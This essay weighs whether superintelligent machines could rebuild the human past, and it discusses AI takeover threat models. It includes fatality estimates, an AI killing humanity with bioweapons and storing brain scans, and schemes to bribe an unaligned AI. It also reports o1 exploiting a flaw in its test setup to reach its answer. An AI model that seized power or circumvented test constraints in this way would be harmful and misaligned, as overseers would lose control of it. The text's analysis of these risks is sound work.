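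They also describe exceptions, which explain how anything old survives. If every member of a population has the same trait and no new mutations occur, the trait will persist indefinitely and carry some information about its origins. Branching also preserves information. If three clerks each copy the original with the same 10% error rate, the majority will be wrong only 2.8% of the time. Biologists can therefore learn more about a remote ancestor from a hundred living descendants than about a recent one from a single line of descent.

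Useless details can be especially good evidence of a shared origin. Sober and Steel take this idea from Darwin, who noted that whales and fish both have fins because fins help them swim, so the resemblance is poor evidence of common ancestry. A shared feature that has no use is better evidence. Scholars of manuscripts reason in the same way. If two copies of Gough contain the same odd mistake, they probably have a common source, whereas they may each have got a sensible sentence independently from his original.

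### Cleland and Turner on the traces of the past

The inequality sets an upper limit but doesn't determine how high that limit is. Philosophers of historical science have long disputed how much evidence survives, mostly in relation to fossils and rocks.

Cleland argues in *Prediction and Explanation in Historical Natural Science* that past events usually leave far more evidence than anyone needs to infer them. A volcanic eruption produces ash, lava and a crater, and any of a huge number of small samples is enough to show that it happened. Geologists are therefore confident that Yellowstone erupted 2.1 million years ago, while nobody can say when Vesuvius will next erupt. Cleland calls this the asymmetry of overdetermination. She argues that it arises because physical processes such as eruptions are irreversible and waves spread outwards from their source, so an event's effects become more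 widespread.

She accepts that traces degrade and may eventually disappear, but thinks critics confuse degrading with destroying. The crater left by the asteroid that probably killed the dinosaurs is buried under a kilometre of younger rock in Mexico, but geologists found it from a circular anomaly in gravity. Evidence of life 3.8 billion years ago comes from carbon in mineral grains a hundredth of a millimetre across.

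Derek Turner, who took the more pessimistic side, wrongly predicted in 2005 that scientists would probably never know what colour dinosaurs were, because fossilisation destroys pigment. Jakob Vinther realised that melanosomes, tiny pigment-bearing structures whose shape varies with colour, might survive in fossil feathers. He recalled in The Scientist's *Debate on dinosaur colors persists after 15 years* that everyone thought he was "just going off on a whim". By 2010 another team had inferred that the small dinosaur *Sinosauropteryx* had reddish-brown stripes on its tail.

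Turner (2015), in *A second look at the colors of the dinosaurs*, concedes that he lost the bet but denies that one success supports general optimism. Each answer raises finer questions, such as whether the hatchlings had the same stripes. Dinosaurs probably also had four types of colour receptor, so the stripes may have looked quite different to them. Turner now thinks that how much information survives is an empirical question that no general argument can settle. He considers betting against all future methods much riskier than betting against present ones. But he still thinks it safe to bet that nobody will ever know exactly how many tyrannosaurs were alive when the asteroid hit, or whether it rained on a given spot 3,000 years ago.

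Cleland is probably right about eruptions and Turner about rain. An eruption leaves many traces that all support the same conclusion, while a shower leaves few, and later showers wash them away. The spreading of waves, on which Cleland partly relies, helps less than it seems to, because light carries an event's effects across space and beyond anyone's reach. Most of what a machine would have to know to rebuild Myddle, such as what somebody ate, said or noticed on an ordinary day, is more like the shower.

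### What AI has read

The use of AI to study human history has begun to test the optimistic side of this dispute. Its clearest successes involve information that had survived but that people could not read.

When Vesuvius erupted in AD 79, it turned a library of papyrus scrolls in Herculaneum to charcoal. The scrolls crumble if anyone tries to unroll them, and their carbon ink barely shows up against the carbonised papyrus in X-rays. Researchers in the Vesuvius Challenge, a prize competition, worked from very detailed X-ray scans. They used software to trace and flatten each layer of papyrus, then a neural network to detect slight differences in texture where ink had dried. In February 2024 the organisers announced that Youssef Nader, Luke Farritor and Julian Schilliger had recovered more than 2,000 Greek letters, about 5% of one scroll, from a text on pleasure.

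A text of 2,000 letters in a 24-letter alphabet contains about 9,000 bits of information, or perhaps 2,000 if Greek is as predictable to someone who reads it as English is to an English reader. That information came from the ink. The network had no model of Greek and processed patches smaller than a letter, so it could not complete words by guessing.

An unsolved cipher also preserves its message, and only the key is missing. Agence France-Presse's *Mixed feelings* (2026) reports that the engineer Carter Church used OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to decode an 1809 letter to one of Napoleon's generals in six hours. Satoshi Tomokiyo, who keeps an online list of unsolved historical ciphers, said in October that AI had cracked most of them since mid-September.

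The simplest ciphers replace each letter with another. There are 26!, or about 4 × 10<sup>26</sup>, ways to do this, so the key contains 88 bits. A random letter carries 4.7 bits and a letter of ordinary English about one, so each letter of the message provides roughly 3.7 bits for checking a proposed key. About 24 letters are therefore enough to single out the right key. Military codes of Napoleon's time often had larger keys, with numbers for whole words. A table that assigns 500 numbers in arbitrary order has about 3,800 unknown bits, and the meaning of a number that occurs only once in the surviving correspondence may remain a guess.

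The third success involved numbers, called seeds, that the US National Security Agency supplied without explanation for a cryptography standard adopted in 2000. The seeds determine the standard's elliptic curves, and some people suspected that the agency had chosen them to create a secret weakness. Human searchers had followed an employee's recollection that the seeds came from a joke phrase. In *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026), Anthropic announced that an internal Claude model had taken under half an hour to trace them to an ordinary random number generator that somebody had started from the clock. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who had offered a bounty for the answer, reproduced the result.

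Each seed has 160 bits, so nobody could find one by trying every possibility. But a year has only about 2<sup>25</sup> seconds. If the clock counted seconds and the searcher knew the year and the generator, only about 25 bits were unknown, and a laptop could try every starting time. A wrong starting time has almost no chance of reproducing a 160-bit seed, so a match almost certainly identifies the right one. This is Leuenberger's idea at a searchable scale, with a short program and a starting point replacing a long string of data. The search works because the process that produced the seeds was simple and isolated, unlike Beddow's life.

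### What AI has guessed

If the evidence is missing, AI can only suggest what would usually have been there. DeepMind's Aeneas does this for damaged Latin inscriptions. In *Contextualizing ancient texts with generative neural networks*, Assael, Sommerschield and colleagues (2025) trained it on about 176,000 inscriptions to find similar texts and use them to propose missing words. They tested it by hiding known letters. For gaps of up to ten letters, the right answer was among its first 20 suggestions 73% of the time. This fell to 58% when Aeneas was not given the length of the gap. It also dated inscriptions to within an average of 13 years of historians' ranges.

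Ten letters of a 23-letter alphabet contain up to 45 bits of information. Even when the right answer is on a list of 20, the historian still has to supply up to 4.3 bits to pick it out. Roman inscriptions are full of stock phrases, which Aeneas can restore because they appear on so many other stones. If the missing text is an unusual name that survives nowhere else, the system may suggest a common name of the right length. That would be a sensible guess about Romans in general, but it would not be evidence of who was buried there.

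Language models trained only on old texts apply the same approach to a whole period. Göttlich, Loibner and colleagues trained Ranke-4B, a family of models released in 2025, on about 80 billion word fragments of historical text. One version was trained on nothing written after 1913, so it contains no information about the First World War. Historians can ask it questions they can no longer ask people who lived then, and its answers reflect what people of the time published.

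The model has no such advantage with people who had not yet appeared in print. In a sample answer, the 1913 version described Adolf Hitler, who was then 24 and unknown, as a German philosopher born in Darmstadt in 1860. The answer reads like an encyclopedia entry of the period, but the model invented everything about him except the language he spoke. A model of Myddle in 1700 would have far less text to learn from, most of it by educated men, and would probably invent equally convincing details about the villagers.

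More information about the individual does help. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), Joon Sung Park and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. A language model then used each transcript to predict how that person would answer a long social survey. The participants took the survey twice, two weeks apart, and their own answers sometimes changed. The model's predictions matched their first answers 85% as accurately as their second answers did.

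A model given only basic facts such as age, sex and political views still reached about 71%, so most of the agreement came from what similar people tend to say. The interview transcripts averaged about 6,500 words, or about 35,000 bits at one bit per character. Even the lowest estimate for a lifetime's memory, based on memory tests, is about 100,000 times larger. The study shows that a machine could predict many of a dead person's opinions from a good interview, but it gives no reason to think the machine could recover what the person never mentioned.

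| Case | Unknown bits | What filled the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 letters of a Herculaneum scroll | About 9,000 | Ink that was still in the scroll |
| Simple substitution cipher | 88 | Regularities of the language |
| One elliptic-curve seed | 160, or about 25 given the method and the year | An exact match with the published seed |
| Ten missing letters in an inscription | Up to 45 | Similar inscriptions and a historian's judgement |
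| An interviewed person | 4 × 10<sup>9</sup> for memories, 10<sup>15</sup> for a brain | About 35,000 bits of interview, then typical answers |
| A person whom no text mentions | The same | Typical people of the time |

The evidence was enough to show whether an answer was right in the first three cases, but in the last two, an enormous number of different people would fit the evidence equally well.

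### What machines could recover

Public events are the easiest part of the past to recover. They affect many people and places, so they leave many partly independent traces, and comparing these can reveal errors in any one source. Gough wrote that twenty men from three of the parish's settlements went to fight for the king in the Civil War, and that thirteen of them died. Machines could check this against muster rolls, burials, pay records and perhaps bones, and might correct it. They would do still better with wars, famines, prices and migrations. The exact order of events on one afternoon would often remain uncertain, even in a famous battle.

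Individuals who left records differ enormously in how much they left. Someone alive today may leave decades of messages, photographs and video, as well as a genome. A machine could use these to reconstruct that person's habits, manner of speaking and main opinions, though whether the result would be the same person is a separate question. If technicians had preserved the brain well enough to scan, the machine would have to guess much less. For Beddow it would have a hostile neighbour's description and some parish papers, from which it could probably learn more about his debts than about his sense of humour.

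Most people who have ever lived left no written record. Advanced AI might still find a person's skeleton and learn from it their sex, approximate age, ancestry, diet and some of their diseases. DNA from living descendants could add a little. Far more people's bones have dissolved. For them, AI could estimate how many people lived in a valley and what their lives were generally like, and then invent plausible inhabitants. Better instruments will improve this picture, perhaps as much as they improved our picture of dinosaurs, but they won't be able to distinguish between two people who left the same few traces.

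Private thoughts are the hardest to recover, because many never affected anything outside one person's head, and the brain that held them has decayed. Indirect evidence is usually weak. Sober and Steel give an example in which an observation is 48 times as likely on one hypothesis as on another, and warn that the favoured hypothesis may still be improbable. Suppose a phrase in the letters of Anne, the invented schoolteacher, were 48 times as likely to come from a woman secretly in love with her sister's husband as from one who was not. If one woman in a thousand in her position had such a secret, the phrase would raise the chance that Anne did to only about 5%.

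The order is not strict, since Samuel Pepys's diary tells us more about his private thoughts than we know about the entire lives of most medieval farmers. But Pepys chose what to write down. A machine could fill in the thoughts he left out, and nearly all of Anne's, with something in character, but it would have no way to check whether it was right.

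## Whether a small motive and a low cost are enough

A superintelligence with any goal has another use for the matter and computing time that reconstructing the human past would take. Suppose the reconstruction would take a share *c* of everything it has, and it would give up a share *k* for it. It will reconstruct the past only if *k* is larger than *c*. Even for a reconstruction full of guesswork, *c* would be negligible, and Moravec predicted directly from this that the machines would do it. But a mind whose *k* is zero would do nothing, however small *c* became.

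Since 2023, several writers on AI risk have argued about how small *k* is likely to be. They have mostly discussed whether a superintelligence that had seized power would spare the people alive at the time, not whether it would rebuild the dead. Sparing the living and rebuilding the dead need different motives, but the arithmetic is the same for both.

### A trillionth of everything

Nate Soares's *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023) gives three reasons why an AI indifferent to humans would not leave them alone. The AI could take the energy in plants and animals as well as the Sun's. If it enclosed the Sun in solar collectors, the Earth would freeze anyway. And people who had built one superintelligence might build a second, which could threaten the first. Soares accepts that there are still horses now that we have cars, but says this is only because some people like horses.

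Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, replied in the comments that Soares ought to work out how much the AI would gain. Christiano guessed that killing everyone would add between a billionth and a trillionth to its resources. The main drawback of sparing people would be that keeping the Earth habitable might slow the AI's expansion by about a month. A trillionth of what humanity earns is about $100 a year. People would spend far more than that to preserve the environment, to avoid killing strangers they hardly care about, or to show respect for gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

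Christiano also thinks it is hard to be confident that an AI would lack so small a motive. He estimates that humans devote more than a millionth of their resources to what weaker creatures want. Expecting an AI to devote less than a trillionth therefore means expecting it to be at least a million times less kind than the only intelligent species we have observed. Soares, in *Niceness is unnatural*, traces human kindness to particular social conditions in which people can often detect those who only pretend to care, and the pretenders do worse. Yudkowsky has listed about ten such accidents of our history. But Christiano argues that if ten different things each made humans a little kinder, other kinds of mind probably have their own sources of kindness.

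He still puts the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about 50%, partly because an AI may have to give up a lot to spare them. If two AIs are at war, one that delays a few days to spare people could lose most of what it would otherwise win, which would make *c* far more than a billionth. A weak AI might also kill people to gain power in the first place.

### Concern for what?

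Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about "something kinda like humans", but he expects this concern not to extend to the humans who already exist. In the discussion under *Cosmopolitan values don't come free*, he says he might pay five dollars to give every fish what it wants, but not if the same five dollars could help fish become wiser and learn the meaning of friendship. Similarly, an AI with a trillionth of its resources set aside for humans might use all of that share on people it had improved to its own taste. Leaving us alone would take few resources, but that doesn't protect us here, because the AI could be kind in another way that takes no more.

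Christiano answers that when ordinary people try to help a creature and it plainly hates the help, they try something else. He says they can avoid murdering it without a complete theory of what it would ideally want. The exchange made Soares think it somewhat more likely that an AI would keep people alive but warp them, instead of killing them.

Another participant in the discussion loathes factory farming and wishes chickens well, but would not mind a future without chickens. This sort of kindness prevents cruelty but doesn't preserve anything. A commenter on Soares's post imagines an AI that respects the boundaries of whatever beings it finds. It would leave existing humans alone, but would have no reason to create humans if there were none. Humphrey Beddow, the Myddle cobbler, is dead, so respect for what weaker beings want could help him only if the AI shared Fedorov's view that the dead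 still have claims, or if living people asked it to bring him back.

A tiny motive could also be a cruel one. One commenter asks why, if an AI's mix of drives is likely to include a trillionth of kindness, it would not also include a trillionth of pleasure in an enemy's suffering. Christiano agrees that an AI might care about us in ways we would hate, and says he is arguing only against complete indifference. Cruelty could lead a machine to simulate past people just as kindness could, so this possibility barely weakens Moravec's forecast, but it is a good reason not to find the forecast comforting.

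### Seventy-seven dollars

Some enthusiasts for rapid AI development argue that the solar system is so large that superintelligences would leave the Earth alone. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024) replies with a calculation. The Earth intercepts a fraction of the Sun's light equal to

(Earth's radius ÷ twice its distance from the Sun)<sup>2</sup> ≈ 4.5 × 10<sup>−10</sup>

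so a shell of solar collectors with a gap for the Earth would lose less than half a billionth of the Sun's output. Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH, had about $170 billion, and the same share of that is $77. He will not send you $77 just because he can afford it.

Yudkowsky points out that Arnault could spend $77 on an expensive cookie, but whether he would depends almost entirely on whether he wants to. Random generosity would not help either, because he would run out of money after about two billion gifts of $77, and there are far more than two billion things he could spend it on.

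Arnault has paid to restore part of the past. After the 2019 fire at Notre-Dame, his family and company pledged €200 million to rebuild the cathedral, nearly three million times the $77. He evidently wanted it rebuilt, but it is one of the most famous buildings in the world, and he has spent nothing on the church at Myddle.

Trade might give an AI a reason to spare people it did not care about. Under the law of comparative advantage, two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything. In Yudkowsky's example, trade cuts the work the more productive country needs for its hot dogs and buns from 26 hours to 25, and the other country's from 50 to 45. But the law does not rule out the stronger country gaining even more by taking the weaker one's land. It also does not guarantee that the weaker party's work will cover its upkeep. After cars arrived, horses could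 still do useful work, but often not enough to pay for their hay.

People could also try to bargain while they still had some power, offering to cooperate if the AI promised to preserve them or their archives. In *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI is unlikely to have anything like human honour, and that nobody could punish a superintelligence for breaking its word.

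A less ambitious AI might take a few gigawatts and stop. Yudkowsky doubts that developers will build one, because they train AI to persist with hard problems. In a 2024 test of hacking skill, OpenAI's o1 was supposed to break into a program, but the program failed to start. The model found a flaw in the test system, used it to start the program, and made the program output the answer. An AI that pursues its goals this way will also want the half-billionth of the Sun's light that reaches Earth, unless it wants something on Earth more.

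Yudkowsky and Christiano both think that an indifferent AI would kill us and that an AI that cared about us could easily spare the resources to keep us alive. Yudkowsky notes that it would not need a large solar system to do so, since eight billion human bodies run on about 800 gigawatts, roughly five millionths of the sunlight that reaches the Earth. The two disagree about how likely an AI is to care, and the 2024 post *What are the best arguments for/against AIs being slightly "nice"?* found that question still unresolved.

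### How many people would die?

Ryan Greenblatt estimates in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) that if AIs acting against their developers' intentions seized effectively all power, about half of the people alive would die on average, and humanity would have a 25% chance of going extinct.

He thinks it about 85% likely that the AIs would have at least a slight motive to keep people alive, either because they cared or because others would reward them for it. He gives a 20% chance that a slight motive would not be enough, so the chance that the AIs have one and it is enough is 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%. After allowing for some chance that the AIs would care a lot or would not want to expand quickly, he puts the risk that industrial growth would wipe out humanity at 15%. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want to kill or drastically alter people and about 5%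 for deaths in the takeover itself. In the remaining 75% of cases, where humanity survives, he expects about 35% of people to die, so expected deaths come to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half.

Greenblatt gives three reasons why a slight motive might fail. An impatient AI might give up far more than a billionth of its resources to avoid a month's delay. Several AIs might be racing one another and be unable to agree to slow down. Or the AI might never get round to it. Greenblatt observes that human organisations almost never do a good job of very small and cheap tasks unrelated to their other work. This last reason applies especially to the dead, because neglecting them gets in nobody's way and they will not complain.

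A reader who replied accepts the logic but puts the chance that the AIs would care even slightly at no more than 10–15%. The reader thinks that if training had gone well enough to give an AI the right sort of care, it would probably not have taken over. The two estimates differ because of *k*, so better figures for the cost would not bring them much closer.

In 2026, Levin objected in *John Clark Levin's Shortform* that Greenblatt's middle outcomes are unlikely. He argues that people would fight back if the oceans were boiling, and would either defeat the AI early or give it a reason to exterminate them. He compares this with airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board. He gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills less than 1% of humanity, an 8% chance that it kills between 1% and 99%, and a 29% chance that it kills everyone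 or keeps only a tiny remnant in zoo-like conditions. If there is a takeover, he expects about 89% of people to die.

Levin also doubts that a rogue AI would weigh gains and losses as carefully as this debate assumes. He writes that when current systems defy people, they have usually slipped into a hallucinating, psychotic or malicious persona. An AI in that condition might kill everyone even if it lost a great deal by doing so, and it might equally forget to keep any records.

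Some of the people these figures count as dead could still be preserved in storage. Greenblatt counts people as dead if an AI scans and emulates their brains without their consent, unless they would accept it on reflection. He also leaves aside simulated humans whom an AI might create later.

### Scans instead of people

AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast published in 2025, has an ending of this kind. Its AI's overriding goal is to make the world safe for the system that designed it. In mid-2030, the AI kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Robots then scan the victims' brains and store the copies "for future study or revival" (quoted in Cityview, 2025).

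The AI in this story has no use for living people, but it keeps the information anyway. Greenblatt's estimates help to explain why. He estimates that protecting the Earth's environment would take under a billionth of the AI's resources, keeping people alive in shelters would take less, and keeping them only as uploads might take a trillionth or less. Scans that nobody runs would need even less. At the memory density assumed earlier, uncompressed scans of everyone alive would fit in about 300,000 tonnes of carbon, or 5 × 10<sup>−17</sup> of the Earth's mass. The machines can then use the planet as they like. Scans also cannot build a rival superintelligence, and the risk that living people might build one was among Soares's reasons for expecting an AI to kill us.

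Storage also lets the machines decide later what to do with the scans. A machine that has kept them, along with some genomes, can run the scanned people as simulations, study them or perhaps grow new bodies for them.

The machine might also be able to trade the scans. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it estimates a one-in-a-million chance of ever meeting a civilisation that would give a planet's worth of matter for them. The expected return is a millionth of a planet, about twenty billion times the mass of the memory, so it hardly matters that the chance is small. When a commenter on Soares's post asked why aliens should be more likely than the AI to want humans in a zoo, the suggested answer was that there may be a great many aliens, and only some need to want this.

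The price could be much lower than a planet, however, because digital copies are easy to make and the first buyer could resell them. A civilisation that wanted to study humans might need only a few thousand, so the AI would have a good reason to scan a sample but a weaker one to scan everybody. It would also have to scan the brains before they decay, when it may be busy with a war.

Yudkowsky and Soares tell this story themselves, and call it the most plausible one they know in which humanity gets to keep living after such an AI arrives. The AI keeps records of the humans who once lived and sends probes to harvest the energy of every star it can reach. It meets distant aliens whose own superintelligence defends them. Some of these aliens buy a copy of the record of Earth and, for their own purposes, run digital humans in a zoo, where the humans can debate whether it was technically true that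 "everyone died".

Yudkowsky and Soares do not consider it a happy outcome if people are scanned and their copies sold. Everyone alive would have died, and on some views of identity a scan does not change that. The copies would belong to the buyer, which would decide whether they live well, suffer or change into something it likes better. Yudkowsky and Soares are no more pleased by the idea of an AI keeping our brains in amber, or a file of how our atoms were arranged, as a memento of how the Earth once was. Soares has considered adding a footnote to his warnings to say that "everyone dies" does not rule out somebody later running a simulation of them, though he does not find this particularly comforting.

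The story is more encouraging about whether civilisation would leave a trace. It also requires much less of the machine than Christiano's argument does, because the machine only has to expect that somebody might care about us, without caring itself. But the scans cover only the people alive when the machines arrive. Beddow would be in the archive only as a few pages of Gough, and any uncopied parish papers would be lost unless they were moved out of Shropshire before the machines dismantled it.

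### Paying an AI that might be in a simulation

David Matolcsi's *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024) describes another way outsiders could reward an AI for sparing humans. The idea dates back at least to a 2007 message-board post by Rolf Nelson. Suppose humans in some possible future build a superintelligence that shares their values and settle much of the universe. They then simulate many societies that are about to build advanced AI. In some of these simulations, a hostile AI takes over.

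If that AI leaves the simulated humans free and changes its own code so that it will never harm them, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. It must make this change before it becomes intelligent enough to find out whether its world is real. If it harms people or starts testing the simulation before making the change, it can expect at most a server to run on.

An AI that takes over the real world cannot tell whether it is one of the simulated ones. If its world is real, sparing the Earth costs it one planet. If the world is one of Matolcsi's simulations, sparing the Earth earns it ten. With a probability *p* of being in such a simulation, it comes out ahead when

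10*p* > 1 − *p*

which means when *p* is above 1/11, or about 9%. The AI does not have to care about humans at all. It has to want planets and take the possibility seriously.

The AI could lose more than a planet by delaying, since galaxies keep moving out of reach as the universe expands. Matolcsi cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that it would lose about one galaxy in five billion by waiting a year. If rival aliens are also claiming space, Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than a hundred-millionth of the reachable resources. He thinks enough people would agree to spend a ten-millionth of their resources on rewards.

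Soares's most serious objection is that humans may have had almost no chance of succeeding. If the chance was *q*, the simulators must hand over a total of more than (1 − *q*)/*q* planets for each planet they want spared. That is nine planets if *q* is 10% and 999 if it is one in a thousand. But Soares suspects that the outcome is already nearly settled. If success would take 75 lucky coin tosses in a row, the total is about 4 × 10<sup>22</sup> planets, and the survivors could hardly provide that even by giving up everything they owned. Matolcsi replies that the relevant chance is that of any civilisation roughly like ours succeeding, starting perhaps 200 years ago, and he sees no reason to think that this is so tiny.

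He concedes that the plan could fail in other ways. The AI might think of so many possible simulators, with such different wishes, that it ignores them all. It might dismiss the whole idea, like a shrewd politician who would never give up a real planet for an imaginary one. It might also kill a large part of humanity during the takeover, because a better chance of winning is worth more to it than the planets it would lose as a penalty.

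An AI that acts for payment will preserve whatever the payer asks for. Matolcsi would give ten planets for leaving living humans in peace but only two for uploads, and he offers nothing for archives or the dead. Someone who cared about Myddle could add it to the list. The plan also gives a friendly civilisation a reason to run simulations that Moravec did not consider, to protect people in worlds where things went badly. It would have to simulate many societies like ours, set in the years before superintelligence. Matolcsi would prefer to fill them with people who feel nothing or with willing actors. If an AI could detect the difference, he would use ordinary conscious people and give them an afterlife good enough to make them glad they had lived.

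### What people keep of their own past

Moravec supported his forecast by pointing to our interest in where we came from. People spend money on that interest, but they have also thrown away much that was cheap to keep.

In a 2013 study for the Library of Congress, the film historian David Pierce traced what had happened to nearly 11,000 American silent feature films. Only 14% survive complete in their original 35 mm release. Another 11% survive complete only in foreign versions or smaller formats, about 5% survive in part, and the rest are lost. Some burned or decayed, because early film stock was flammable and unstable. Studios destroyed others because they saw no further use for silent films once films had sound, and the old ones took up storage space and contained silver that could be sold. Universal destroyed most of its remaining silent films in 1948, while people who had made them were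 still alive.

The web is closer to Moravec's case, because storing a page costs almost nothing. In 2024 the Pew Research Center reported that 38% of a sample of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible ten years later. At that rate, half of all pages would disappear from their original addresses in about fifteen years. The cause is usually neglect rather than a deliberate decision. For example, a company closes or redesigns its site and nobody is responsible for keeping the old pages, which is Greenblatt's point about tiny priorities.

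Many of those pages survive elsewhere because the Internet Archive, a non-profit library in San Francisco, had copied them. It spends tens of millions of dollars a year, less than a millionth of world output. One organisation that wants to preserve the past can therefore make up for millions of owners who do not, if it copies their pages before they disappear.

Governments are more selective. The US National Archives permanently keeps only 1–3% of federal records, and its budget is less than 0.01% of federal spending. Research on the origin of life, which Moravec himself used as a comparison, is a small field that depends on space agencies, science budgets and a few private foundations. Even if it cost a billion dollars a year, which is probably too high, that would be about 0.001% of world output.

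All these shares are far above Christiano's billionth. If a superintelligence cared enough about the human past to give it even a thousandth of the share of resources that we do, it could keep everything it found. Many of our losses happened because storage was expensive, so they are a poor guide to what a superintelligence would lose, since storage would take very little of its resources. The vanished web pages are a better guide, and they suggest that cheap storage does not prevent much loss when nobody is attending to what is kept.

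What people protect also depends on what they like. In *Won't AI want to keep us happy and healthy*, Yudkowsky and Soares note that pandas have passionate defenders, while the giant earwig and the gastric-brooding frog went extinct with little notice. An AI with a similar drive might keep Newton's papers and discard Myddle's, or preserve humans but remove loneliness or music.

Yudkowsky and Soares call the comparison wishful thinking, because it assumes that an AI would share a human drive. The record of human preservation does not refute that objection, because it comes from a world with many owners, where some people care about the past and most do not. When Universal destroyed its silent films, some survived because collectors and foreign archives had other prints. In 1978 a construction crew in Dawson City, Yukon, dug up more than 500 reels. The town had used them to fill in a swimming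 pool because the distributors had not wanted to pay to ship them back. A single machine in control of the Earth could be much more thorough than Universal, and there might be no other copies.

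## What follows for us if rebuilt pasts are common

Anyone who expects machines to replay human history many times has to consider whether this is one of the replays. Moravec told Platt that there could be no more than one original of our world but any number of later copies made by the machines, so we are more likely to be living in a copy. In *Pigs in Cyberspace*, he wrote that the present moment "almost certainly is" a replay, and that we have no way to check from where we are.

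Suppose machines run *N* replays of Myddle in 1700, each with a conscious Richard Gough. Then *N* + 1 men have sat in that church and planned a history of the parish, and one of them was the original. They all see the same surroundings, so none of them can tell by looking around whether he is the original. If there is one replay, each man has a one in two chance of being the original, and if there are 999, he has a one in 1,000 chance.

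The absence of machines that can replay the past doesn't show that we came first, because people in a replay of 2026 would also see a world without them. Bostrom accepts that we could be in a very early generation, before any simulations exist, and asks how likely this is. If replays are common and everyone with experiences like ours guesses that they came first, almost all of them are wrong.

### Bostrom's three alternatives

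Moravec took it for granted that the replays would happen. Bostrom's 2003 paper does not, and argues only that at least one of three things is true:

1. Almost no civilisation at our level survives to become posthuman, with most of the technology that physics allows.
2. Almost no posthuman civilisation runs a significant number of ancestor simulations, perhaps from boredom or conscience.
3. Almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

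The argument rests on a formula for the simulated fraction:

*f*<sub>sim</sub> = *f*<sub>P</sub> *f*<sub>I</sub> *N* / (*f*<sub>P</sub> *f*<sub>I</sub> *N* + 1)

- *f*<sub>sim</sub> is the fraction of all people with human-type experiences who live in simulations.
- *f*<sub>P</sub> is the fraction of human-level civilisations that reach the posthuman stage.
- *f*<sub>I</sub> is the fraction of posthuman civilisations that are interested in running ancestor simulations, or that contain individuals with both the interest and the resources.
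- *N* is the average number of ancestor simulations that an interested civilisation runs.

If a civilisation has *H* members on average before it becomes posthuman, each ancestor simulation also contains about *H* people. For every *H* real people there are then *f*<sub>P</sub> *f*<sub>I</sub> *N* *H* simulated people. Dividing the number of simulated people by the total gives the formula, because *H* cancels out.

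Suppose one civilisation in a hundred becomes posthuman and one in a hundred of those is interested in running simulations, so *f*<sub>P</sub> = *f*<sub>I</sub> = 0.01. The result then depends on how many each interested civilisation runs.

| Simulations per interested civilisation (*N*) | Simulated people for each real person | Simulated fraction (*f*<sub>sim</sub>) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | About 0.0001 |
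| 10,000 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | About 0.99 |

The planet-sized computer described earlier could run a million human histories in about 15 seconds, even in the most demanding case. If every civilisation that survived and was interested spent a year running histories on one, such civilisations would have to be rarer than about one in 200 trillion to keep *f*<sub>sim</sub> below 1%. This is why the first two alternatives have to be worded as "almost no".

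Bostrom's example for the first alternative is a swarm of tiny self-replicating robots that destroys all life and builds nothing afterwards. A superintelligence that killed its makers would still have the technology to replay their history, so it makes more sense to count it as a posthuman civilisation and ask whether it is interested in doing so. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what such machines want, and the same thing happens nearly everywhere, then *f*<sub>I</sub> is close to zero and we are probably not in a simulation.

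### A correction to the formula

Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011), in *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, point out that the formula wrongly assumes every civilisation has the same average population. As an invented example, suppose there are only two civilisations. In the first, 99.9 trillion people live before it dies out. In the second, 100 billion people live before it becomes posthuman and runs nine replays of its history. The formula gives 82% as the fraction of people who are simulated. But there are 100 trillion real people and 0.9 trillion simulated ones, so the true fraction is under 1%.

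Bostrom and Kulczycki offer two repairs. The first assumes that civilisations which never run many simulations do not have vastly larger populations than those that do. Their populations could be up to a million times larger without breaking this assumption. If simulating civilisations had 100 billion members before becoming posthuman, the others would need more than 100 million billion to break it. At 20 billion people per generation, that would take about 100 million years, which seems ample time either to die out or to develop the technology.

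The second repair uses what we know about our own place in history. It ranks everyone by how close their birth was to the invention of the first processor to run at one megahertz. Each history has at most one person with rank one billion, so a longer-lasting civilisation adds no extra people at that rank. A draft paper, *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, reports serious errors in both repairs, found during an attempt to write them out in formal logic. It corrects the errors and finds the resulting arguments much less impressive.

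If the argument is about people at a particular time, the answer can differ between periods. Machines might run 1,000 replays of all human history, plus a million that cover only the century around 2000, if they are mainly interested in the years just before superintelligence. Gough would then have 1,000 simulated counterparts, while each of us would have about a million.

### What this does to the prediction

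In the first version of his paper, from 2001, Bostrom challenged a "transhumanist dogma", the belief that humanity has a real chance of becoming posthuman and then simulating its own ancestors. He concluded that this belief is false unless we are already in a simulation.

The reasoning limits which combinations of beliefs make sense. Someone who gives the first two alternatives a combined probability of 70% has to give the third at least 30%, and so should think there is about a 30% chance that they are simulated. Someone who is 90% sure that advanced civilisations survive and run many replays of their histories should be about 90% sure of being in a replay, and if they find that absurd, they have a reason to doubt their forecast about those civilisations.

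Simulated versions of this century could outnumber the original even if no other civilisation in the universe ever ran a simulation. If the machines we build replayed our history a million times, there would be a million simulated versions of this century and one original.

The prediction about our own successors has a further difficulty if simulated civilisations can run simulations too. In *A Bayesian Approach to the Simulation Argument*, the astronomer David Kipping (2020) describes a family tree with the original civilisation at the top. Suppose the original runs 1,000 replays, a tenth of those run 1,000 each, and the bottom layer has too little computing power to run any. Of the 101,001 civilisations in the tree, only 101 ever run a replay. So if we are in this tree, there is a 99.9% chance that our machines will never replay anything.

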